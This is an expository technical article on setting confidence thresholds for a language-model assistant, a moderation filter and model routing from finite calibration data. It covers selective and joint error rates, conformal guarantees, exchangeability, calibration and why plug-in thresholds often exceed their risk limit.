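# Choosing thresholds for model outputs from finite calibration data: sampling error and the guarantees that survive it

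## Thresholds, output policies and calibration data

An assistant built on a language model drafts an answer to every question and gives each draft a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a fixed number, the threshold, the assistant shows the answer. Otherwise it replies that it does not know. Raising the threshold withholds more wrong answers but also more correct ones. The operator wants the assistant to answer as often as possible while giving wrong answers to at most 5% of all questions. To choose the threshold, the operator has 500 questions for which people have marked the drafted answers right or wrong.

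The 5% limit applies to the questions users will ask, and the 500 are only a sample of those. A threshold that gives 5% errors on the sample may give 4% or 7% in use. Researchers in statistics and machine learning study this problem under several names, including selective classification (prediction with an option to abstain) and conformal risk control (a way of setting thresholds with a guarantee that holds regardless of the model's quality). The problem arises wherever a deployed system uses a cut-off to decide how to act, as in content moderation or medical triage.

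An *output policy* is the rule that decides what a system does with an input or a candidate output. Write $x$ for a question, $s(x)$ for the confidence score of the drafted answer and $t$ for the threshold. The assistant's policy is to release the draft if $s(x) > t$ and to abstain otherwise. Let $y$ record whether the draft is right, so that one labelled example is the pair $z = (x, y)$. The *loss* is the harm counted on one example under a given threshold:

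$$\ell(z;t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(x) > t \text{ and the draft is wrong,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A wrong draft with a score of 0.85 has a loss of 1 at a threshold of 0.8, where the assistant gives it as an answer, and a loss of 0 at a threshold of 0.9, where the assistant abstains. Assigning abstentions a loss of 0 is a choice. It means that an assistant that never answers satisfies any limit on the loss, so the operator must want answers as well as a low loss.

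The *true risk* is the expected loss over the whole population of cases that the system will meet, $R(t) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(Z;t)]$, where the capital $Z$ stands for a case drawn at random from that population. Nobody can observe it directly. What the operator can compute is the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the *calibration set*, meaning the $n$ labelled examples set aside for choosing the threshold:

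$$\hat{R}_n(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(Z_i;t).$$

Here $n = 500$, so each wrong answer released adds 0.2 percentage points to the empirical risk, and 25 of them bring it to 5%. The *risk limit* $\alpha$ is the highest true risk the operator accepts, here 0.05. The operator wants the lowest $t$ for which $R(t) \le \alpha$, which they could calculate if they knew the true probabilities.

### Two error rates

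An error limit of 5% of all questions is different from one of 5% of the answers given. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.8 the assistant answers 300 of the 500 questions, and 21 of those answers are wrong. The error rate is 21/500, or 4.2%, of all questions, which is within the limit, but 21/300, or 7%, of the answers given, which exceeds it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the share of errors among accepted cases, here 7%, the *selective error rate*.

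Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, express the difference in terms of probability. The error rate over all inputs is the joint probability that a prediction is wrong and the system accepts it. The selective error rate is the conditional probability that a prediction is wrong, given that the system has accepted it. The joint probability equals the conditional one multiplied by the *coverage*, the fraction of inputs that the system answers: 0.07 × 0.6 = 0.042. At low coverage, the joint probability is much smaller than the conditional one. An assistant that answered only 20 of the 500 questions, and got every one wrong, would have a selective error rate of 100% but an error rate of 4% over all questions.

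Which rate to limit depends on whose risk is being measured. Traub and colleagues regard the conditional rate as the informative one for a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted, whereas the joint rate describes the danger of an undetected error for any case that enters the system. A stricter threshold can never raise the joint rate, because it can only remove wrong answers from the count, but it can raise the conditional rate if the answers it withdraws are correct. For example, withdrawing ten correct answers from the 300 raises the conditional rate from 7% to 7.2%.

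The gap between two models' error rates can depend heavily on whether errors are divided by questions asked or by answers given. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and answered 26% incorrectly, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and answered 75% incorrectly. Per question asked, the newer model made about a third as many errors. Per answer given, the gap is much smaller, with error rates of 54% (26/48) for the newer model and 76% (75/99) for the older one.

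Some benchmarks use yet another denominator. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, the "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including abstentions. At its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. Under the scoring rule that Artificial Analysis (2025) published, a correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention scores zero, so about 12% of all questions received a wrong answer. That is roughly 13% of the answers given (leaving partial answers aside) and 57% of the responses that were not correct, so a limit of "at most 5% errors" is ambiguous unless it specifies the denominator.

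### Three forms of threshold policy

The simplest policies release or block a whole output. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studies systems that must allow or block a message, or keep or discard a retrieved document, with no human available to handle doubtful cases. The score measures the evidence of harm, so the system allows a message only when its score is below the threshold, and a lower threshold is stricter. Doubtful messages are blocked, which is the conservative action. The risk is the share of harmful messages among those allowed, a selective error rate. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related policy, which keeps an existing decision rule except where a score indicates that switching to a fallback would reduce the risk by enough. The paper tests this policy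 on COVID-19 radiographs and on routing questions to a language model's thinking modes. The assistant's "I do not know" is an especially convenient fallback because it can never be a wrong answer, as other fallbacks can.

In all these cases the threshold is applied outside the model. It could also go into the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's summary, proposes test instructions that tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, so the model must apply the threshold itself. Training a model to do this is hard, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites an earlier attempt in which a model failed to learn distinct behaviour for different values of $t$. Models that only report a confidence score typically need an external rule to turn it into a decision.

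A long answer is seldom entirely right or entirely wrong, so some policies filter its individual claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, describe systems that split a response into claims, score each one and delete those that score below the threshold. Their example is a reply by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. The reply gives the recommended age, the number of doses and the months between them, and any of these could be false on its own. The loss is still defined for the whole response and is 1 if any remaining claim is false, so $n$ counts prompts, not claims. For a 90% probability that no false claim remained, the filter had to delete nearly all of the shingles reply. At 63%, and with a better scoring function, the filter kept almost all of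 the reply. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) states the same kind of rule with an uncertainty score, keeping claims at or below the threshold, and separates this score from the check against a reference that determines whether a claim is supported. The assistant needs the same separation because every new question gets a score, but the operator has labels only for the 500.

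A threshold can also limit how far a new policy departs from a safe one, where a policy is a probability distribution over actions in a given context, as in reinforcement learning. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy, whose risk is already under control, and an untested policy optimised for performance. The threshold caps the ratio of an output's probability under the optimised policy to its probability under the safe one. A cap near zero gives almost exactly the safe policy, a very large cap gives the optimised one, and values in between give mixtures of the two. In protein design, one of the paper's examples, the loss is 1 when cells cannot express the proposed sequence. The cap changes how often the system proposes such sequences, but not the loss of any given sequence. The calibration data come from the safe policy, not from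 the policy that will run.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Calibration has two meanings. The older one is a property of a score. Cherian and colleagues give the standard example of a forecaster who is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was a 70% chance of rain. For the assistant, this would mean that 70% of all drafts with a confidence of 0.7 are right. In the second meaning, an operator calibrates by choosing a threshold on held-out labelled data, which is why that data is called the calibration set. Messoudi and Mansar warn in a footnote that choosing a threshold this way does not recalibrate any probabilities.

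Neither kind of calibration requires the other. Squaring a calibrated score turns 0.9 into 0.81, which no longer matches the frequency of right answers. But the questions stay in the same order, so a threshold of 0.81 on the new score releases exactly the answers that 0.9 released on the old one. Conversely, a score that assigns 0.7 to every question is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the drafts are right, but it can't help the operator choose which questions to answer. The operator could only answer all of them, with 30% errors, or none.

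Measured scores also show that a model can become less well calibrated while separating classes better. Messoudi and Mansar report the expected calibration error, the average gap between scores and observed frequencies, and a measure of how well the scores separate two classes, where 0.5 is chance. On a set of Stack Overflow documents, a small open model had a calibration error of 0.051 and a separation of only 0.599. Fine-tuning raised its calibration error to 0.16 but improved its separation to 0.81. Good calibration also does not necessarily carry over from one use to another. Jev, a commercial model whose developer advertises calibrated probabilities, had a calibration error of 0.034 on a moderation dataset and 0.29 on a set of scientific documents. An operator who relied on the first figure when filtering papers would greatly underestimate the calibration error, which is a good reason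 to collect labelled examples from the intended use.

### Independence, exchangeability and held-out data

The 500 questions carry information about the next one only if all 501 are suitably drawn from the same source. The usual assumption is that the operator draws each question independently from one fixed population. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that this is sufficient for the basic guarantees of conformal prediction but stronger than necessary. Those guarantees need only *exchangeability*, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same under any permutation of the examples' indices. The examples must include the next question as well as the calibration set. If there are no ties, the next question then has a probability of exactly 1/501 of having the highest score of the 501.

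Suppose the operator has a log of 10,000 questions, picks 500 at random for labelling and then picks one more at random. These 501 questions are exchangeable, because every order of drawing them was equally likely, but they are not independent, because each question drawn leaves one fewer of its kind in the log. Suppose instead that the 500 come from 50 users who asked ten questions each, and that the next question comes from a new user. Questions from one person tend to resemble each other, so the sample holds less information than 500 independent questions would. Exchangeability also fails, because swapping the new question with an old one changes which questions tend to resemble each other.

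Exchangeability also fails when calibration examples come from the training data. In an extreme case, the model has memorised the 500 questions and their correct answers. Every draft is right, the empirical risk is zero at every threshold, and the operator concludes that the assistant may answer everything, even though 30% of its answers to new questions might be wrong. Ordinary overfitting has the same effect to a lesser degree, because scores and answers look better on training examples than on new ones. *ReCIRC* (2026) states the usual remedy as an assumption that the data used to fit the model are independent of the calibration and test points, so the fitted model can be treated as fixed.

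In practice this means splitting the data. For their moderation dataset, Messoudi and Mansar used 2,000 examples for fitting and for building the list of candidate thresholds, 849 for choosing thresholds from that list, and 850 for testing the result. The assistant's prompt and the formula for its confidence score need the same separation, because if the operator tunes either of them on the 500 labels, those labels become training data. However, examples reserved for calibration can't be used to improve the model.

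### What is random in a guarantee

For a threshold fixed in advance, only the next case is random, and $R(t)$ is a single unknown number. A threshold chosen from data is different. Write $\hat{t}$ for the operator's choice. Another 500 questions would have led to another $\hat{t}$, so $R(\hat{t})$ itself varies from one calibration set to the next, and a guarantee has to specify how it treats this variation. One kind averages over it:

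$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z_{n+1};\hat{t})] \le \alpha.$$

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, is explicit that this expectation runs over all $n+1$ data points, the calibration set and the next case together. This is an *average guarantee*. A *high-confidence guarantee* treats the two separately:

$$\mathbb{P}(R(\hat{t}) \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here the true risk is already an average over possible next cases, and the probability is only over the draw of the calibration set. The user picks $\delta$, the tolerated chance of an unlucky draw. Messoudi and Mansar set it at 0.10, and their version assumes independent sampling, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

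Suppose that half of all possible calibration sets lead to a true risk of 2% and the other half to 8%. The average risk is 5%, so the average guarantee holds at a limit of 5%, but half of the operators who follow the procedure get an assistant whose risk exceeds the limit. Now suppose that 95% of the sets lead to a risk of 4% and the remaining 5% to a risk of 40%. The high-confidence guarantee holds with $\delta = 0.10$, but the average risk is 5.8%, above the limit. The high-confidence guarantee is more natural for an operator, who normally has one calibration set and runs one threshold for months, but it doesn't cap the risk for the calibration sets that exceed the limit.

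Both forms average over questions. Suppose 90% of questions are on common topics, where 3% of answers are wrong, and 10% are on rare topics, where 23% are wrong. The overall risk is then 5%. Cherian and colleagues found that filtered model responses were substantially less likely to be correct on subjects that the model's training text probably covered thinly.

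## The best threshold if the true probabilities were known

Suppose the operator of the question-answering assistant knew the exact probability that each drafted answer is wrong. The operator would not need the 500 labelled questions, because there would be nothing to estimate, but would still have to decide which questions to answer. The best rule for making that decision is the benchmark for any threshold chosen from data.

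Joshi and colleagues state the problem for an arbitrary existing policy, the baseline. A new policy should agree with the baseline in as many cases as possible while keeping the true risk within the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{P}(\pi(X) = \pi_0(X)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) \le \alpha.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the baseline, $\pi$ is the new policy and $R(\pi)$ is the probability that the new policy's action causes a loss. The assistant's baseline is to answer everything, so agreement with the baseline is the same as coverage. In a clinic with an established protocol, agreement measures how often the new policy matches what the staff are used to.

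### Spending a risk budget

The solution depends on two probabilities for each case $x$. Let $g_0(x)$ be the probability of a loss if the system follows the baseline, and $g_*(x)$ the lowest probability of a loss under any available action. The difference, $\Delta(x) = g_0(x) - g_*(x)$, is the reduction in risk from switching to the best available action. Joshi and colleagues prove that an optimal policy follows the baseline where $\Delta(x)$ is below some threshold $\tau$ and switches where it is above.

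The reason is that the limit $\alpha$ leaves only a fixed amount of risk for keeping the baseline. Even a system that switched everywhere would have risk $G_* = \mathbb{E}[g_*(X)]$, which leaves $B = \alpha - G_*$. Keeping the baseline on a case $x$ adds risk $\Delta(x)$, weighted by how common the case is. Every case counts equally towards agreement, so the operator keeps the cases with the smallest $\Delta(x)$ first and stops when the added risk reaches $B$.

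If $G_*$ exceeds $\alpha$, the problem is infeasible. This can't happen to an assistant that can abstain, since abstaining carries no risk, but it can happen to a system that must choose between two fallible models. If the baseline's own risk is within the limit, the constraint is slack and the best policy is to keep the baseline. Otherwise the constraint binds, and the optimal policy has a true risk of exactly $\alpha$.

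The ranking should depend on the reduction in risk, which can differ greatly from the baseline's risk. Suppose a small model can pass questions to a larger one. On one kind of question, the small model errs 40% of the time and the large one 38%; on another, 20% and 2%. The second kind should go to the large model first, even though the small model makes fewer errors on it than on the first kind. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) ranks queries by the small model's error probability alone and proves that a threshold on it gives the lowest cost for a required accuracy. The proof assumes that the large model costs more, that the error probabilities are calibrated and that the large model is equally accurate whichever queries it receives. On a task of extracting camera settings from search queries, the last assumption nearly held, since the large model scored 0.928 on the queries passed to it and 0.932 overall.

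*Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to several classes of query, each with its own confidence threshold. At the optimum, the smaller model's excess error over the larger one is the same at every threshold that is not at an extreme of its range. If it were higher at one class's threshold, the operator could send more queries from that class to the larger model and fewer from another, and meet the same error limit while sending fewer queries overall.

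### A worked example

Suppose 60% of the assistant's questions are easy, 30% are medium and 10% are hard, with error probabilities of 1%, 10% and 40%. The operator can tell the types apart but knows nothing else about a question. If the assistant answers every question, it gets $0.006 + 0.030 + 0.040 = 7.6\%$ of them wrong, which is over the 5% limit.

Abstaining has no risk, so $\Delta(x)$ is the error probability and the budget is the full 0.05. The easy questions use 0.006 of it and the medium ones 0.030, which leaves 0.014. Answering all the hard questions would use 0.040, so the assistant can answer $0.014/0.040 = 35\%$ of them.

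A limit of 5% on the selective error rate gives a slightly different answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) solves this version, and the solution is again a threshold on the error probability. Each answer now adds its error probability minus 0.05 to a total that may not exceed zero. The easy questions contribute $0.6 \times (0.01 - 0.05) = -0.024$ and the medium ones $0.3 \times (0.10 - 0.05) = 0.015$, which brings the total to $-0.009$. Answering all the hard questions would add $0.1 \times 0.35 = 0.035$, so the assistant can answer $0.009/0.035$, or about 26%, of them.

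| Policy | Questions answered | Wrong answers per question asked | Wrong answers per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Best policy for 5% of all questions | 93.5% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Best policy for 5% of answers given | 92.6% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Abstain at random to meet 5% of all questions | 65.8% | 5.0% | 7.6% |

Both best policies answer some questions with a 40% chance of error, eight times the limit, because the limit applies only to the average.

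Random abstention has to discard a third of the answers to meet the limit on all questions, and it can't lower the selective error rate. Joshi and colleagues measured similar waste when they routed multiple-choice questions from a small Qwen model to a much larger one that reasons before answering. With an error limit of 30%, routing by estimated benefit sent 48% of questions to the large model, compared with 63% for random routing, and used 19% less computation.

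No policy can answer more than 93.5% of questions under the limit on all questions. The argument follows the proof by Joshi and colleagues. A policy scores one point for each question it answers, minus 2.5 (one divided by the threshold of 0.40) times the error probability. An easy question then adds 0.975 points, a medium one 0.75 and a hard one nothing, so the average score over all questions is at most $0.6 \times 0.975 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.81$. Coverage equals the average score plus 2.5 times the risk, and the risk is at most 0.05, so coverage is at most $0.81 + 0.125 = 0.935$. The factor of 2.5 also shows that raising the limit from 5% to 6% would let the assistant answer another 2.5% of questions.

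An older formulation, which Franc and colleagues trace to C. K. Chow's 1970 work, sets a penalty for each abstention instead of a limit. The best rule then abstains whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty. In the example, the 5% limit produces the same threshold as treating an abstention as 0.4 times as bad as a wrong answer. The limit still implies a penalty, but operators who find a penalty hard to choose may find a limit easier.

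#### Ties at the threshold

A threshold alone cannot select 35% of the hard questions, because they all have the same error probability. A threshold just below 0.40 excludes them all and gives a risk of 3.6%, while one just above 0.40 includes them all and gives a risk of 7.6%. To use the whole budget, the assistant has to treat questions with identical scores differently, for example by answering each hard question with probability 0.35. Ties don't matter in the cost formulation, because answering and abstaining are equally good at the boundary.

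Franc and colleagues include such an acceptance probability in their solution. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that a limit on the share of abstentions also requires randomisation in general, but not if cases exactly on the boundary have zero probability. Joshi and colleagues avoid randomisation by assuming that no single input has positive probability, so some fixed subset of the hard questions always has the right size. The assistant could pick out that subset with, say, a rule based on the questions' wording. An operator who dislikes both random selection and an arbitrary rule can stop at the medium questions and lose 3.5 percentage points of coverage. The loss would usually be much smaller with a fine-grained score.

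### Calibrated scores and the risk below a threshold

A real system has a score in place of the true probability. Let $S$ be a score for the risk of harm, let $Y = 1$ if harm occurs, and let the system act only when $S < \tau$. Write $m(u)$ for the actual frequency of harm among cases with score $u$. Messoudi and Mansar relate the selective error rate to calibration through an identity:

$$R(\tau) = \bar{S}_\tau + \bar{D}_\tau.$$

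Here $\bar{S}_\tau$ is the average score of the cases the system acts on, and $\bar{D}_\tau$ is the average of $m(S) - S$ over the same cases, which is how much the score understates their risk on average.

By definition, $R(\tau)$ is the average of $Y$ over the cases the system acts on. Among cases with the same score $u$, the average of $Y$ is $m(u)$, so $R(\tau)$ is also the average of $m(S)$ over the cases the system acts on. Splitting $m(S)$ into the score $S$ and the remainder $m(S) - S$, and averaging each part separately, gives the two terms of the identity. If the score is exactly calibrated, the second term is zero. The first is at most $\tau$, so setting $\tau = \alpha$ is enough to keep $R(\tau)$ within the limit $\alpha$.

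Setting the threshold equal to the target error rate is often far from the best choice. In the example, a threshold of 0.05 on the true error probabilities would let the assistant answer only the easy questions, for a coverage of 60% and a selective error rate of 1%. An operator with an exactly calibrated score could do better without any labels. The average score of the released answers would equal their error rate, so the operator could raise the threshold until that average reached 5%, and the assistant would then also answer 26% of the hard questions.

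This requires exact calibration, and a low average calibration error is not enough. The second term of the identity averages over only the selected cases, whereas the usual measure of calibration error averages over all cases. Suppose a moderation system gives a risk score of 0.02 to 10% of messages, but 22% of those messages are harmful. The system is perfectly calibrated on the rest, which all score above 0.05. Its average calibration error is only $0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.02$. But with $\tau = 0.05$, it allows the misjudged messages and no others, so 22% of what it allows is harmful.

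In general, an average error of $\varepsilon$ permits an error of up to $\varepsilon$ divided by the share of cases selected among the selected cases. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) derives the same bound for its own measure, the largest calibration error over any interval of scores, weighted by the interval's probability. It also shows that another measure, the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated score, can be badly misleading. In its example, 75% of cases are positive and every case starts with a score of 0.75. Lowering the score very slightly for every positive case and raising it very slightly for every negative one leaves it almost identical to a perfectly calibrated score, but a threshold of 0.75 then gets every case wrong.

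Language models are often far from calibrated. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open models on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while the actual error ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the dataset. It is therefore unsurprising that setting $\tau = \alpha$ exceeded the limit in 42% of the settings where Messoudi and Mansar could measure the risk.

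### Wrong scores and wrong thresholds

Some of these failures come from the threshold and others from the score. Suppose the assistant's score halves every error probability, giving 0.5%, 5% and 20% for the three types. An operator who trusts it expects a 3.8% error rate from answering every question, but the actual rate is 7.6%. The score still ranks the types correctly, so this is a threshold error, and a better threshold with the same random choice among the hard questions restores the optimal policy. A threshold that is too permissive breaks the error limit, and one that is too strict reduces coverage unnecessarily.

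Now suppose the score gives medium and hard questions the same value, 17.5%, which is their combined error rate. This score is perfectly calibrated, but after answering the easy questions, the assistant can only choose at random among the rest, so it reaches the 5% limit at a coverage of about 85% instead of 93.5%. If the score ranked hard questions as safer than medium ones, coverage at the best threshold would fall to 74%. In both cases the assistant stays within the limit if the operator sets the threshold correctly, and the flaw in the score only reduces how many questions the assistant can answer.

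*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) makes this separation precise for yes-or-no decisions with fixed losses. It splits the extra loss, compared with deciding from the true probabilities, into two parts. One part comes from miscalibration, and moving the threshold removes all of it, provided that the actual frequency never falls as the score rises. The other part comes from cases that share a score but have different true probabilities, as the medium and hard questions do above. Neither moving the threshold nor recalibrating the score can remove this second part.

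Held-out labels are well suited to choosing the threshold. Once the score is fixed, the threshold is a single number, and the risk at each value is an average that can be estimated directly from labelled examples. Improving how the score orders questions is a much larger task because it requires learning which features of a question make an error likely.

Rescalings that preserve the order, like the squaring described earlier, don't help with this. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared several scores on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which can reorder cases slightly when there are many categories. It consistently improved calibration but left the shortfall from a perfect ordering largely unchanged.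 Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall the most, because it changed which images ranked as doubtful.

Kotte shows that if a fraction $\mu$ of all drafts is wrong, even a system that orders them perfectly must abstain on at least $(\mu - \alpha)/(1 - \alpha)$ of cases to bring the selective error rate down to $\alpha$. For a given $\alpha$, only a better model can lower this minimum. For the assistant the minimum is 2.7%, which it would achieve by withholding only wrong answers. The best policy based on question types abstains on 7.4%, so the operator loses 4.7 percentage points of coverage by knowing only the type. On a standard test of name extraction, where a 72-billion-parameter model had an average error of 24%, a limit of 10% required abstaining on at least 15.6% of inputs. For a 3-billion-parameter model with an error of 42%, the minimum was 35.6%.

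Joshi and colleagues show how far the two kinds of error can be separated when the score comes from training data. If the fallback can never cause a loss, as with abstention, their method for choosing the threshold keeps the average risk within the limit however poor the score is. A poor score reduces agreement with the baseline only through the cases it puts on the wrong side of the threshold. In a simulation with a limit of 18%, a policy using the true probabilities agreed with the baseline in 91.4% of cases, and one using a score fitted to 250 examples agreed in 89.6%. The errors are harder to separate if the fallback can cause a loss, because a poor score can send cases to a fallback that is worse than the baseline. Switching more often may then raise the risk, and their guarantee allows the average risk to exceed the limit by a small amount that shrinks as $n$ grows.

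## Why a threshold that fits the sample often breaks the limit

A real operator does not know the error probabilities and has only the 500 labelled questions. The obvious method is to lower the threshold as far as the sample allows. A limit of 5% permits 25 wrong answers among 500, so the operator stops just before the assistant would release a 26th. This is the *plug-in threshold*, the most permissive threshold whose empirical risk is within the limit, with no correction for sampling error. For slightly more than half of the samples an operator might draw, the true risk at this threshold exceeds 5%.

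### The distribution of the true risk

Suppose scores are continuous, so no two drafts tie, and answering every question would break the limit. Some threshold $t^*$ then has a true risk of exactly 5%. Each calibration question has a 5% chance of producing a wrong draft that scores above $t^*$, so the number of such drafts in the sample follows a binomial distribution with 500 trials and a mean of 25.

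If that number is 26 or more, the operator has to stop above $t^*$, and the true risk is below 5%. If it is 25 or fewer, the operator can lower the threshold past $t^*$, down to the 26th-highest score among the wrong drafts, and the true risk ends up above 5%. With $k$ permitted errors,

$$\mathbb{P}(R(\hat t) > \alpha) = \mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

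For $n = 500$, $k = 25$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this probability is 55%. It is more than half because about 8% of samples contain exactly 25 such drafts, and the operator goes past $t^*$ in those samples too.

The same argument works for any other risk $r$ below the error rate of answering everything: the chance that the true risk exceeds $r$ is $\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Bin}(n,r) \le k)$. These probabilities are the upper tail of a Beta$(k+1, n-k)$ distribution, here Beta(26, 475), which also describes the 26th smallest of 500 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The 500 numbers divide the interval into 501 gaps with the same average length, and the 26th number lies 26 gaps from zero. The average true risk is therefore 26/501, or 5.19%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. (The true risk can't exceed the error rate of answering everything, so the distribution is cut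 off there. This matters only if that rate is close to 5%.)

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proved the binomial formula for conformal prediction, showed that it is exact for continuous scores, and traced it to the classical theory of tolerance regions. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) calculated the average error of an uncorrected sample quantile. For a target coverage of $C$, when $nC$ is a whole number, average coverage falls short by $C/(n+1)$. Here that is 0.95/501, or 0.19 percentage points, which is the same excess.

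More labels make the excess smaller but hardly less frequent:

| Labelled questions | Wrong answers permitted | Chance that the true risk exceeds 5% | Average true risk | Average true risk when over the limit | True risk exceeded by one calibration set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 62% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| 500 | 25 | 55% | 5.2% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 52% | 5.02% | 5.3% | 5.5% |

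The standard deviation of the true risk falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, a rate that Angelopoulos and colleagues also give for conformal prediction. But the chance of exceeding the limit approaches one half, because the plug-in rule leaves no margin below the limit. A larger sample brings the true risk closer to the limit, but the risk still falls above it about as often as below.

Convergence to the best threshold therefore does not guarantee compliance with the limit. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) finds the same gap for teams that use offline test scores to decide whether to release a change to a language-model system. Its plug-in thresholds converge to those that a team with exact knowledge would choose, and the worst-case risk of any single released change converges to $\alpha$. But the probability that this risk is at most $\alpha$ need not approach one.

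### The Neyman–Pearson simulation

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested the plug-in rule in a simulation where they could calculate the true error exactly. Neyman–Pearson classification limits the more serious of two kinds of error, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy, and minimises the other within that limit. The serious error is misclassifying a class 0 case, and its rate is the share of class 0 cases misclassified.

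Each simulated data set had 1,000 cases, each equally likely to belong to either class. Each case's score was drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for class 0 or 2 for class 1. The classifier assigned a case to class 1 if its score exceeded a cut-off, and the plug-in rule chose the lowest cut-off that misclassified at most 5% of the class 0 cases in the sample. Across 1,000 data sets, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true class 0 error rate of at most 5%.

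The binomial formula predicts this. The number of class 0 cases varies around 500 between data sets, and 5% of it is rarely a whole number, so the rule usually rounds the permitted number of errors down. Rounding down lowers the predicted failure rate from 55% to about 51%.

Tong and colleagues also tried five-fold cross-validation. They split the class 0 cases into five parts, measured the error rate on each part and chose the cut-off from the average of the five. Again only about half of the classifiers met the limit. Cross-validation corrects for judging a model on the data used to fit it, but this simulation involved no fitting. The average over five equal parts is the error rate of the whole sample, so it is just as misleading when the sample happens to contain unusually few high-scoring class 0 cases.

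In a further simulation, they chose the cut-off from an empirical ROC curve (a plot of the two error rates against each other) calculated on a separate test set. None of the chosen classifiers had an error rate above 5% on the test data, but about 30% had a true error rate above 5%. This failure rate is lower than in the first simulation but still six times the 5% they were willing to tolerate.

### Estimation error and selection bias

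A threshold can look safer than it is for two reasons. The first is estimation error, which affects even a threshold fixed before anyone looks at the labels. Suppose the operator tests a single threshold whose true risk is 6%. Its empirical risk averages 6% across samples, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. In 20% of samples, the assistant makes 25 errors or fewer, so the threshold passes.

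The other mechanism is selection. Suppose the operator has 20 candidates, each with a different formula for the confidence score and its own fixed threshold. Suppose all of them have a true risk of 6% and, for simplicity, that their errors are independent. Each candidate has a 20% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or 99%. Whichever passing candidate the operator deploys will break the limit. The lowest of the 20 empirical risks will be about 4% on average. Picking the lowest estimate makes it biased, even though each of the 20 is unbiased on its own.

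Selection affects thresholds on a single score much less, because their errors are nested. The assistant releases every wrong answer at a threshold of 0.8 that it releases at 0.9. If a threshold with a true risk of 6% passes, then $t^*$, which is stricter, must also pass. The chance that at least one threshold with a true risk above the limit passes is therefore the chance that $t^*$ passes, 55%, whether the operator compares three such thresholds or thousands. Selection still has a small effect, as the chosen threshold has an empirical risk of 5% but an average true risk of 5.19%.

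Vovk notes that guarantees for a threshold set this way closely resemble those for a fixed rule tested on held-out data. In the example, both give the same limit. If a fixed policy makes 25 errors on 500 questions, the usual one-sided 95% confidence limit for its true risk is 6.9%, which matches the last column of the table.

This protection depends on a monotone loss, one that never rises on any example as the threshold becomes stricter. The selective error rate, however, can rise. The plug-in rule picks the most permissive threshold that keeps this rate within the limit on the sample, even if the rate exceeds the limit at stricter thresholds.

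Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often the plug-in rule exceeds a limit on the selective error rate. In their synthetic trials, with 200 calibration examples and a limit of 5%, the rule exceeded the limit in 49% of trials when 10% of all cases were errors, in 73% when 30% were, and in 70% when half were. With 10% errors overall and a limit of 20%, accepting every case would have met the limit, and the rule never exceeded it in 100 trials.

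They found similar failures on real data, using repeated random splits so that calibration and test examples were exchangeable. The rule broke its limit in 34–52% of splits for a detector of AI-generated images and in 20–68% for detectors that identify faulty machines by sound. The sound scores were only slightly better than chance at separating faulty machines from normal ones. With one of these scores and a limit of 20%, the rule accepted only about 3% of recordings on average but still exceeded the limit in 68% of splits. The score was too weak for the system to safely accept many recordings, so the rule mostly selected small groups that happened to contain few errors in the calibration set.

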